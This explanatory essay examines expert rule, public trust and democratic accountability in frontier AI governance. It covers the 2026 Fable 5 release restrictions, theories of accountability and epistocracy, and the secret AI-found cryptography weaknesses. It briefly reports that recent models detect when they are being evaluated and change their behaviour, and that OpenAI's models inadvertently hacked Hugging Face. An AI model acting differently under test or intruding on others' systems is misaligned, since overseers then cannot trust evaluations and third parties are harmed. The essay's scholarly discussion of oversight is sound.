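# Expert Rule, Public Trust and Democratic Accountability in the Governance of AI

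## What technocracy, trust and democratic accountability mean

Governments leave many decisions about complicated technologies to specialists. Toxicologists work out how much of a chemical to allow in drinking water, engineers certify aircraft, and most people accept the results without looking at the evidence. Artificial intelligence has revived an old argument about this practice. Some people argue that only technical experts can judge whether a powerful AI system is safe, and that everyone else should rely on them. Critics reply that even trusted decision-makers owe the public the power to question and replace them.

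The argument took a concrete form on 9 June 2026, when the AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 to the public, together with a related model, Mythos 5. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said its goal was to bring advanced AI to as many users as possible, "as quickly and as safely as we can". Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Axios that Fable 5 had first gone through internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts by staff to make the model misbehave) and adversarial testing by outsiders (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The model also passed certain risky requests, such as some about cyberattacks or biology, to a weaker model that could not carry them out. Specialists had judged the model safe enough, but ordinary readers could not repeat their tests and had to take that judgement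 on trust.

The US government barred foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the country. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company suspended access for everyone. Officials said they feared that hostile actors would "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. About two weeks later, officials let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and by the start of July they had lifted the restrictions. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI similarly restricted its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, offering it only to "trusted partners" before releasing it publicly on 9 July.

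Anthropic objected to how officials had made their decision and, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". These criteria are reasonable, but a process could meet all of them and still give the public no say.

Models like these are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies know most about them, largely because they build them. Few other organisations can afford the computing power to train such a model, and the developer's staff hold the training records and run the first tests. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trust but Verify* that frontier companies "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". California's frontier AI law, SB 53, therefore leaves the companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it,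 and empowers government bodies to verify what they say. Experts also move to these companies. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

Giving outsiders access to AI companies' files might not close the gap between what the companies know and what outsiders know. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and training logs does not solve this problem. The problem also limits what the companies know, which weakens the case for deferring to them but hardly puts anyone else in a better position.

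### Technocracy and what it is not

Technocracy is an arrangement in which people hold decision-making power because of their expertise, and voters or elected officials have only weak control over them. Gordon (2025), in *Technocracy*, traces the word to William Henry Smyth, a California engineer who coined it in 1919 to mean "rule by technicians". In the 1930s, an American movement of that name wanted engineers to run the economy and certificates for units of energy to replace money. The word now has a milder meaning. It covers states where experts run all areas of government, with Singapore as Gordon's standard example, and single areas run by experts, such as central banking.

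The political scientist Daniele Caramani (2017) argues in *Will vs. Reason* that technocracy is distinctive because experts set the goals of policy as well as choosing the means. Technocracy rests on the assumption that ordinary people lack the time, skills and information to identify their own collective interest. By this reasoning, people who cannot judge what experts do should not be able to punish them for it. Caramani is describing an ideal type, and real institutions combine technocracy with other elements. Still, the inference about punishment matters in debates about AI, because it is easy to move from saying that the public cannot evaluate a model to saying that the public should have no power over those who can.

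Expert advice differs from expert rule because an adviser has influence but no power to decide. For example, a scientist may tell a minister that an AI model could help someone attack a power grid, but the minister decides whether to allow the model. The distinction becomes less clear when the minister cannot assess the advice and always follows it. Caramani places advice and rule on a single scale, with consultancy by experts at the weak end and central planning at the strong end.

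Epistocracy gives more political power, such as extra votes or vetoes, to people judged more knowledgeable, whereas a technocracy can leave everyone's vote equal but take the decision away from voters.

Technocracy is hardest to distinguish from ordinary delegation, in which elected officials give an agency a task and keep the power to overrule it. Nearly every modern state delegates to some degree, and two American court decisions show how fine the differences can be. Since 1935 the Supreme Court had let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates business, from dismissal except for causes such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held by six votes to three that the president may dismiss them at will. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central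 bank. Congress set up both bodies, but the FTC is now under closer elected control than the Federal Reserve.

That distance also has no single measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that Congress can still take back an agency's powers, reorganise it or abolish it. Justice Gorsuch noted, however, that a president would probably veto a law that shrank agencies now under presidential control, so Congress might need a veto-proof majority. He and the dissenting justices suggested that Congress might never have granted such broad powers had it known the commissioners would lose their independence. The ruling therefore gave the president more control over the agencies and may have left Congress with less. How technocratic an arrangement is depends on how broad the experts' task is, whether they choose the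 goals, how easily elected officials can reverse their decisions, and which elected officials can do so.

### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007), a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as an official or an agency, must give an account to the forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The relationship has three stages. First, the actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. Second, the forum can question the actor, so that there is a debate. Third, the forum can pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences. A relationship that lacks any of these stages falls short of accountability. This definition is narrower than the common use of "accountability" as loose praise for good government, and it can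 be checked against the facts.

The information stage fails most visibly. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The administration had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September, so people outside the process could not compare a company's tests with the framework.

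Debate can fail even where some facts are known. Some American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The developer keeps the method a trade secret, which already damages the first stage. Rost also finds that when the program makes errors, neither the developer nor the court system that uses it has to justify itself before any organised forum. Journalists have criticised the program in detail, but nobody is obliged to reply to them.

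A body that reports and answers questions looks accountable, so consequences are easy to leave out. Bovens gives the example of public agencies that publish reports and set up panels of citizens or clients, though the panels often cannot pass judgement or impose a sanction. He says that an actor who faces no possible consequences is only volunteering information, but he does not insist on formal penalties. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still get a wrong put right, and an audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister.

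All three stages can work for AI, at least for fairly simple systems. Rost judges accountability "strong" at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which by early 2025 had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. The agency reviews devices before sale and publishes summaries of its decisions. Advisory committees and Congress ask questions, and the agency can order recalls or withdraw a device. These are one analyst's ratings, and most of the devices are narrow tools whose performance the agency's reviewers can still assess, while frontier models are much harder to review.

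Bovens's definition also separates accountability from related concepts. Transparency helps a forum but does not create one. Public consultation gathers opinions before a decision, whereas accountability comes afterwards, although officials who expect hard questions may behave better in advance. Control is broader than accountability because it includes giving orders. The June restriction on Fable 5 was a form of control, but it was accountable only if the officials who imposed it had to explain themselves to someone who could do something about it.

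Accountability is democratic when decision-makers must inform the public or its representatives, answer their questions and face consequences. In a parliamentary system, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants and agencies, and each answers to the one before it. A private AI company is outside this chain of delegation because voters delegated no power to it. It can still be held accountable, since the body that holds an actor to account need not be its superior. Courts, for example, are not the superiors of the people they try. But someone has to create the company's obligation to answer, usually by passing a law.

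### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Trust is willingness to rely on someone without checking, while exposed to harm if they fail. It involves more than reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Hawley. A person may count on a colleague to provide lunch although the colleague has made no commitment to do so. If the colleague doesn't bring lunch, the person has no grounds to feel betrayed. If the colleague had made a commitment, betrayal would be a fair reaction, which is a sign of trust. People also rely on chairs and the weather, which cannot betray them.

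Dependence on an institution does not prove trust in it. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill made this point in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She argued that drinking tap water is some evidence of trust in the water company, because people who really doubt it can boil the water or buy bottles. Where nobody can opt out, behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. People cannot opt out of much of the risk from frontier AI. Someone who never uses Fable 5 could still be harmed if a stranger used it to attack a hospital's computers.

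A person or body is trustworthy if they are in fact competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, whether or not anyone trusts them. (The policy label "trustworthy AI" means something else, that a system meets official standards.) O'Neill's best-known argument depends on the distinction between trust and trustworthiness. She argues that we should aim to trust the trustworthy and no one else, whereas politicians and professional bodies often speak of rebuilding trust as if more of it were always better. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she says in her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, where her example is the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and would have done better to trust less. *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture at Gresham College, adds that misplaced trust is worthless to those who give it but can be quite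 valuable to people in the business of duping others.

O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, holds that well-placed trust "grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance". People trace a claim to its source, ask questions, and watch whether promises are kept. Such checking is compatible with trust because no check is ever complete, as she says, and trust has to cover what remains. Inquiry into someone's record and honesty gives a reason to trust them about the rest.

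She opposed piling up disclosure, since readers who cannot assess the documents may end up more confused than before. She also blamed Britain's use of targets and league tables for distorting professional work, as when hospitals pursued shorter waiting lists at the expense of medical priorities. She wanted "intelligent accountability", in which professionals explain themselves to independent people with the time and experience to weigh the evidence. For a frontier model, those people would mostly be other experts. Her argument supports outside scrutiny of AI companies, but it does not settle who should choose the reviewers or who can dismiss them.

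Legitimacy is the right of a body to make binding decisions, as distinct from people's willingness to accept them. Rost, drawing on political philosophy, ties it to whether those in charge can justify a decision with reasons that the people bound by it can follow and could accept. A body can have either legitimacy or trustworthiness without the other. A laboratory with a perfect record of spotting dangerous models would not thereby have the right to ban one, while an elected government that is bad at judging models may still have that right. Arguing that experts should decide because they know best therefore requires a further premise, and much of the dispute over expert rule is about what that premise could be.

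### Five questions to put to any proposal

Nearly all plans for governing frontier AI promise expertise, independence and transparency, so it is easier to tell the plans apart by asking five plainer questions.

1. Who writes the standard? "Safe enough" is a threshold that somebody has to fix. A body that fixes it is setting a goal, which in Caramani's account is where expert power begins.
2. Who pays? Testers who hope for another contract from the company they are testing have a reason to go easy on it. A public agency with a small budget may have to lean on the company's own results.
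3. Who sees the evidence? A regulator, a legislative committee, independent researchers and the general public are four different audiences, and a plan that opens the files to one of them may keep them shut to the others.
4. Who can stop a release? In June 2026 the executive branch could, within days of the launch, and the same administration later let the release resume. Under a purely voluntary scheme only the company can.
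5. Who can remove the deciders? Voters can remove a president, who since *Slaughter* can remove an FTC commissioner. No voter can dismiss the executives of an AI company or the staff who sign off its safety tests.

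## The case for letting experts lead the regulation of frontier AI

People who want experts to lead AI regulation can accept that the public should have some say. They argue that certain features of frontier models make ordinary politics a poor way to control them. They offer at least five arguments, which support quite different amounts of delegation. For instance, a good reason to let specialists test the models may not be a reason to let them decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

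### Complexity

To find out whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, a tester has to understand computer security, know how to draw out the model's full abilities and notice when it has detected that it is being tested. Few people can do all of this. Supporters of expert-led regulation argue that these people should do the testing, because a bad tester may pass a dangerous model or hold back a useful one.

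Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, shows how hard it can be for non-experts to judge technical claims about AI. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme for signing digital messages. The other is a new way to attack a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. A layperson could follow a test of an attack on a signature scheme in which the attackers receive a message and try to forge its signature. But an attack that only reduces the work needed to break a cipher has no such visible result. Even a computer-checked proof settles the matter only after an expert confirms that the theorem matches the claim people care about.

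This is a strong argument for having specialists do the testing, and probably for having them write the detailed technical standards too. The testing proposals of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, depend on it. But the argument doesn't give specialists any special claim to choose the goals. The economist Glen Weyl and the blogger Scott Alexander have argued over how much experts miss even on technical questions.

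### Speed

Legislatures often take years to pass a law, while new models arrive every few months. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a joint statement by intelligence agencies about AI-powered cyberattacks: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August on an industry letter whose signatories also expected more attacks, and more complicated ones, within months.

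Those are forecasts, and a government timetable that soon looked too slow is better evidence. In June 2026 President Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that by 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) was urging operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the move. If Congress had written the June dates into law, it might have had to amend them within six months.

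But the officials who moved so quickly worked for an elected president. The need for speed is a stronger argument against detailed statutes than against elected control. It supports letting an agency act first and explain itself afterwards, perhaps through emergency orders that lapse unless legislators renew them.

If no public body can act in time, the companies will decide alone. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so they had to consider investors as well as safety.

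### Secrecy

A precise description of a weakness can also serve as instructions for exploiting it. If officials cannot tell voters about a finding without also telling attackers, a small group has to decide what to do about it, at least until the weakness is fixed.

This argument justifies keeping the contents of particular findings secret only while they remain dangerous. It does not justify hiding that a problem exists, which body is handling it or what rules that body follows. It also does not exempt the small group from review, since legislative committees already question intelligence agencies about classified programmes in closed session.

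### Catastrophe

Voters judge governments largely by results. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. Yet the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about 15 dollars of later damage. Politicians who follow such incentives will underspend on prevention.

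Voters at least get further chances to learn from floods. An AI catastrophe might be the first of its kind and impossible to undo, so punishing the government afterwards would be little use. On this argument, some body must therefore be able to act on forecasts, before any harm occurs. Of the five arguments, this one supports delegating the most power, including the power to refuse a release.

This argument also has the most awkward weakness, because the lack of experience that prevents voters from judging the danger also makes it hard for anyone to judge the forecasters. If an expert body blocks a model and nothing terrible happens, nobody learns whether it prevented a disaster or kept a good model out of use. Elected governments can also commit themselves to long-term protection. The Dutch government began decades of work on sea defences after a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953,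 although the fact that it took a flood supports the argument that voters struggle to judge dangers they have not experienced. An expert veto limited to a short list of dangers, with thresholds that legislators have approved, would address much of the worry without giving forecasters general power over the technology.

### Lobbying and short-term politics

A delay of a few months can cost an AI company a lot of money, while the benefit of caution is spread thinly over millions of people who may never notice it, so the company has more reason to lobby. Elected officials need campaign money and must soon face voters, so they may favour policies that bring benefits before the next election. An appointed official with a fixed term and a secure salary can more easily resist these pressures.

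The usual evidence comes from central banking. A government facing an election may want low interest rates even if inflation follows. In a 1993 comparison of rich countries, the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation without measurably slower growth. The correlation covers only a small number of countries, and it may arise because countries that dislike inflation are more willing to set up independent central banks.

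The argument justifies protecting expert regulators from dismissal, but they can still be required to explain their decisions in public. Protection from dismissal has become harder to provide in the United States. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss at will the members of a new AI commission modelled on the Federal Trade Commission. To avoid this, the commission's defenders would have to persuade the courts that it was more like the Federal Reserve.

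### Aviation, drug approval and central banks

People already let experts make risky decisions about aircraft, medicines and money, and supporters of expert-led AI regulation argue that AI should be no different. The comparison is fair, but AI only partly shares the advantages of those fields.

Aviation is the easiest case. Passengers, airlines and manufacturers all want aircraft not to crash, and they can all see when one crashes. Investigators recover the flight recorders and publish what went wrong. An aircraft type may fly for decades, so regulators can learn from millions of flights. The public can therefore tell whether the engineers are doing well without knowing any engineering.

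Drug regulators have good measurements too, because companies must run controlled trials before selling a drug. But there is less agreement on goals, and trials can't settle how much uncertainty patients should tolerate. A dying patient may accept a risk that a healthy one would refuse. In 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration because they thought it was approving treatments too slowly.

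Some governments set the goal of monetary policy and leave the experts at the central bank largely free to decide how to meet it. The British government sets the inflation target, currently two per cent, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the bank's governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why.

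Parts of AI regulation look like this, because a regulator can measure whether a model gives working instructions for a known kind of attack, and failures in use leave evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions one such failure from July 2026, when OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner. But a developer may replace a model within months, before a long record can build up, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently in them. There is also no agreed figure for how much catastrophic risk is worth accepting in return for, say, faster medical research. The comparison therefore supports expert testing for specific dangers much better than expert control over whether, or how fast, companies should build more powerful systems.

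### Whether knowing more gives a right to rule

Even if experts would make better decisions, supporters of expert rule still have to explain why that entitles experts to make them. The philosopher Jason Brennan comes close to providing that explanation in *Against Democracy* (2016), though the book is about voting in general, not AI.

Brennan starts with juries. If a jury convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence, or out of spite, most people would say that it has wronged the defendant and that the state should not enforce the verdict. He infers that people have a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions made incompetently or by an incompetent body. Elections help decide who goes to war and who goes to prison, and many voters know little about politics. Brennan sees the vote as a tool, valuable for what it produces, so he thinks we should adopt some form of epistocracy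 if it would produce better government than equal voting does.

In one form of epistocracy that Brennan considers, an elected legislature would still make the laws, but a body of people who had shown their competence could veto them. An expert panel with power to block an AI release would be a much narrower version of this. Brennan does not want a handful of specialists to run everything, and his conclusion depends on evidence that epistocracy would work better. Nobody has yet produced such evidence on a large scale.

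David Estlund, the philosopher who coined the term "epistocracy", had already rejected the inference from expertise to authority in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He grants that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others, but he denies that this gives them authority. A dietitian may know better than her neighbours what they should eat, but she has no right to control their shopping. Estlund argues that one person's authority over another needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably doubt any choice of who counts as wise. For example, educated people might share a class or racial bias that no test of knowledge would detect.

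Brennan replies that he need not show that the competent deserve power, only that the incompetent should not hold it over others. This is clever but incomplete, because taking power from one group leaves it with another, and those who lose their votes can still ask why they should accept the new arrangement. In frontier AI they could point to an obvious source of bias, since many of the best-qualified judges work for the companies or might like to.

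Estlund requires democracy to be fair and also to do better than chance at reaching good decisions. He doesn't think fairness is enough, because a coin toss is fair too. If elected governments did not meet that standard in handling catastrophic risks, his case for their authority over those risks would weaken.

Other political theorists doubt that elections are as uninformed as Brennan suggests. Landa and Pevnick (2019) defend representative democracy as a special form of epistocracy, because well-designed institutions can select unusually competent people and give them reasons to decide well. Pevnick, in *The Epistemic Appeal of Representative Democracy*, gives the example of Barney Frank, an American congressman who specialised in financial regulation. Frank did no primary research, but legislators like him learn enough to question those who do, and colleagues who share their values defer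 to them. This creates a chain of accountability from voters to technical experts. Bagg (2018) argues in *The Power of the Multitude* that even if ordinary people are as incompetent as the critics claim, elections stop elites from capturing the state for private ends more reliably than the alternatives do.

### Specialists who answer to amateurs

Jonathan Bendor, a political economist at Stanford, would leave the work to specialists and make them answer to people who know less. *On Accountability and Hierarchy* (Bendor and Swistak, 2024) sets out the reasoning mathematically, representing an organisation as a network in which an arrow runs from each reviewer to the person under review and nobody reviews themselves. Suppose that everyone has a reviewer. A path that runs from any member to their reviewer, then to the reviewer's reviewer, and so on must eventually return to someone it has already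 passed, because the organisation has a finite number of members. Reviewing everyone therefore requires a loop. A pure hierarchy has no loops, so it always leaves somebody at the top whom nobody reviews, and adding a supervisor above that person leaves the new supervisor unreviewed.

One loop of review is not enough, however, to prevent rule by a closed group. If two generals review each other, each has a reviewer, but the soldiers beneath them can do nothing about either. Bendor and Swistak prove that an organisation avoids rule by one person or a closed group only if every member can review every other member, directly or through a chain of reviewers. In a large country, elections complete these chains because citizens who are subject to officials can judge the people at the top.

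Reviewers often know less than the people they review. Bendor and Swistak call this a "Weberian tension", after the sociologist Max Weber, and show what avoiding it would require. If each member has exactly one specialty, every review can be free of the tension only when all members share the same specialty. If an organisation has several distinct classes of specialists, avoiding the tension puts a closed group in charge, with at least one top specialist from each class and no review of one class by another. An AI safety board would be like this if its biologists answered only to biologists and its programmers only to programmers.

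Presidents and dictators, like voters, have to judge experts who know more than they do. Barack Obama was not a physicist, but he had to judge the performance of his energy secretary, Steven Chu, who had won a Nobel Prize in physics. The public's ignorance of machine learning is therefore a poor reason to remove the public from the chain of oversight, since nearly everyone else in it is an amateur about most of what they oversee.

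The theorems deal mostly with who reviews whom, not how well they do it. Bendor and Swistak call a tension "easy" if the reviewer has high-quality information about the specialist's performance, and "hard" otherwise. They think the director of a veterans' hospital is easier to review than the Secretary of State. In an interview for Harrison's *Why the Experts Should Answer to the Amateurs* (2024), Bendor suggests judging experts by their track records where good data exist, as in baseball or drug development. If climate models were consistently wrong, he says, people should stop listening to the scientists who built them.

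Forecasts of AI catastrophe have hardly any such record. A regulator could start one by making companies publish predictions before each release, such as how often a model's safeguards will fail. Outsiders could then compare those predictions with what happened. This would help with common failures, but much less with a disaster that has never occurred.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

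A hard review of this kind came up at the end of 2026. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

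There is a good case for withholding the methods. When someone finds an ordinary software bug, the maker can usually fix it and then publish the details. Here the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so banks, websites and device makers may have to replace the affected systems, which takes years. Defenders can start without the method because they already know what to replace them with, so publishing it would help attackers more. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

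It is unclear how much time secrecy will gain. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they point out that American laboratories are not the only ones. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* describes an earlier attempt at secrecy. In March 2026 Google announced a quantum algorithm for breaking a common form of encryption but withheld the algorithm itself, which stayed secret for only a few days.

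Outsiders have to take a lot on trust. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards or explained whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely. The companies say that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but nobody outside can check this without the dates. The companies also wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", whereas the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", which does not rule out a narrow one. In the same statement, the companies argued against slowing legitimate research of this kind. They may well be right, but they were defending their own freedom with evidence that only they and a few officials had seen.

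Some private companies knew more than the public. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed but could not share all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two methods that secure much of the internet. In its guidance, the NSA told operators of sensitive systems to remove several unapproved methods but, as Matishak and Martin point out, did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. Without a fuller explanation, people speculated online, and some feared that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

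Several bodies could check the claims without publishing the methods. The NSA has the mathematicians to do it, but it reached its assessment "in consultation with" the companies, and an agency that also reads foreign communications can have its own uses for an unpublished weakness. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre offers a partial second opinion. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). But the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. He also left Britain's deadline for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030, so not all officials who accepted the discovery changed their timetables.

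Independent cryptographers could do more by examining the December findings under a confidentiality agreement and publishing only their view of how serious the findings are. Their view would carry more weight if the companies did not choose them. Anthropic had already used independent cryptographers for separate findings about lattice cryptography, the basis of several post-quantum standards. It gave those results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November, two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that, against the current US standards, the new attack needed vastly more computation than the best earlier ones. CIRG expected the attack to improve but still recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems.

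Another route is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that they have a result without revealing how they got it. In March, Google used one to support its researchers' claim that they could break a form of elliptic-curve cryptography with 1,175 logical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Experts had thought it would take at least 20 times as many. A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan soon found that the first version of the proof could also "prove" false claims, including that the attack needed none of a basic type of logical operation. Google's researchers corrected the flaw in April. Outsiders had caught a real error without seeing the secret method, which is encouraging, but a proof of this kind cannot show how soon a hostile state will find the same method.

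Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes related proofs that would let users check which model produced a response. These too would verify a technical fact but not the company's conduct, which someone else would have to examine. In the United States, the congressional intelligence committees could do this, since their members answer to voters and can question officials and executives in private. They could ask for the discovery dates, compare them with the date of the first report to the government, and bring in cryptographers with security clearance to judge the answers. They could also ask when the secrecy will end, since the companies' statement gives no date for publishing the methods.

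## The argument that appeals for public trust in AI protect expert control

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had an unusual reason to ask for trust, because publishing their evidence about cryptography would have helped attackers. Governments and companies also ask the public to trust AI when there is no secret to protect. Some scholars object that they are then treating a dispute over who should make decisions about AI as a problem with the public's attitude, and leaving that problem to experts.

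### The argument in four steps

Several critics defend parts of this argument, though none sets out the whole. A hypothetical case shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a city wants to use an AI system to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud, and many residents object. Some think the system will make mistakes. Others think the city should investigate tax evaders instead of poor people, or don't want the system's vendor to have their data.

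1. Officials describe all of these objections as a lack of trust in AI.
2. To increase trust, they send out leaflets explaining the system and pay for an independent certificate.
3. Specialists decide what the certificate should cover. They choose accuracy, security and equal error rates for different groups, which they know how to measure, and test the system against that list.
4. The system passes and the city starts using it. Residents who worried about mistakes have had an answer. Residents who objected to the programme itself have not, because the certificate doesn't cover whether the city should have such a programme. If they keep objecting, officials may decide that they need more reassurance.

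Officials and specialists have made every decision, although nobody has silenced these residents. Critics conclude that asking for trust protects expert control, because nobody has to discuss whether to build a system, what it is for or whom it should serve. That conclusion wouldn't hold in a city whose elected council had already debated those questions in public and voted for the programme. There, a certificate would be a sensible next step.

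People who say they distrust AI may distrust the people in charge of it. Bareis (2024), in *Guest Blog*, mentions a friend who distrusted AI because she thought EU politicians had let big technology companies get "greedy and rich" instead of regulating them. A pollster would probably record her as lacking trust in AI, but making AI more accurate wouldn't address her complaint. Computing's *The age of mistrust, and why it’s AI’s biggest problem* quotes a speaker who said that 84 per cent of the British public feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest, a fear about the government's conduct that could be right.

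### How "trustworthy AI" became an official label

Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, could not find who first used the phrase, but links its popularity to an expert group that the European Commission set up to write ethics guidelines. The 52-member group published a first draft in December 2018 and its final guidelines in April 2019. The Commission then proposed an "ecosystem of trust" in a February 2020 white paper. By 2021, official bodies in the United States and China were also using the phrase "trustworthy AI", and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had "Trustworthy" in its title. The EU then wrote the term into law in its AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024.

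The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, was already criticizing the label in 2019. Freiman quotes him calling it "a marketing narrative invented by industry, a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers". Metzinger had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By his account, industry representatives insisted on dropping them, and the group wrote about "critical concerns" instead. He and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, later described the group's few ethicists as "nothing but a fig leaf".

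Metzinger saw the negotiations, so his account is good evidence that a discussion of whether to allow certain systems turned into one about how to make systems trustworthy. He was also on the losing side, though he still thought the group's work was the best starting point anywhere for further discussion. The AI Act later restored one of his red lines by banning social scoring.

Metzinger also called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because he thinks only humans can be trustworthy. Many philosophers agree, arguing that an AI system, like a chair, can fail people but can't betray them. Others reply that we trust guide dogs and institutions, which aren't individual humans either. Freiman has the more practical worry that people who call a system trustworthy may blame it when it fails and overlook the company that built it. This could well happen, but if the label changed to "reliable AI",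 as some philosophers propose, the same specialists would still write the same list of requirements.

### Trust in the policy documents

For *The problem with trust*, Krüger and Wilson (2022) read more than 100 publications about AI and society, including 29 government strategies and white papers. They argue that many of the writers treat trust as a commodity that governments can produce and use, and pay little attention to whether AI systems deserve it. They trace this to the need for data, since people who trust a service will use it and so supply the data that the system learns from.

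Some of the passages they quote fit this description well. The Nordic Council of Ministers wrote in 2017 that trust "can be regarded as a type of gold for the Nordic countries". A Belgian strategy warned that when public trust is lacking, "innovation is off the table". Cédric Villani, in his 2018 report on French AI policy, feared that widespread public distrust of AI was "liable to curb its development". All three passages present distrust as an obstacle to AI, and none mentions that people who distrust AI might have good reasons.

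Krüger and Wilson are less fair to the World Economic Forum. The Forum wrote in 2017 that "whether or not we are comfortable with AI may already be moot" and that we must keep working on trust in systems that will transform our lives. They take this to mean that since AI is already here, we had better find ways to trust it. Their paraphrase leaves out control, although the Forum's stated aim was to keep AI "within the boundaries that we set for it".

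They also admit that their sample is selective, so they can't show how common this way of writing is. Their explanation fits frontier AI poorly, because the developers took much of their training data from the internet without first gaining the public's trust.

In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis argues that the EU never defines trust and uses it mainly as a selling point. The Commission wrote of digital technology in its 2020 white paper that "people should be able to trust it", and called trustworthiness "a prerequisite for its uptake". One stated purpose of the AI Act is to promote "the uptake of human centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Bareis is right that both texts emphasise uptake, but he cuts off his quotation from the Act too early, leaving out the same sentence's promise of a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

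A similar criticism applies to the draft report on AI and user trust by the American standards agency NIST (2021). Its abstract says that the user "has to trust the AI because of its complexity and unpredictability". One could just as well conclude that nobody should use a complex and unpredictable system for anything important. The words "has to" leave out that option, as well as whoever decided that people should use the system. A patient whose hospital uses AI to read scans may have no alternative, but as O'Neill's tap-water example shows, her dependence on the system is poor evidence that she trusts it. The draft also deals with trustworthiness as users perceive it, so researchers who followed it could record rising trust in a system that hadn't improved.

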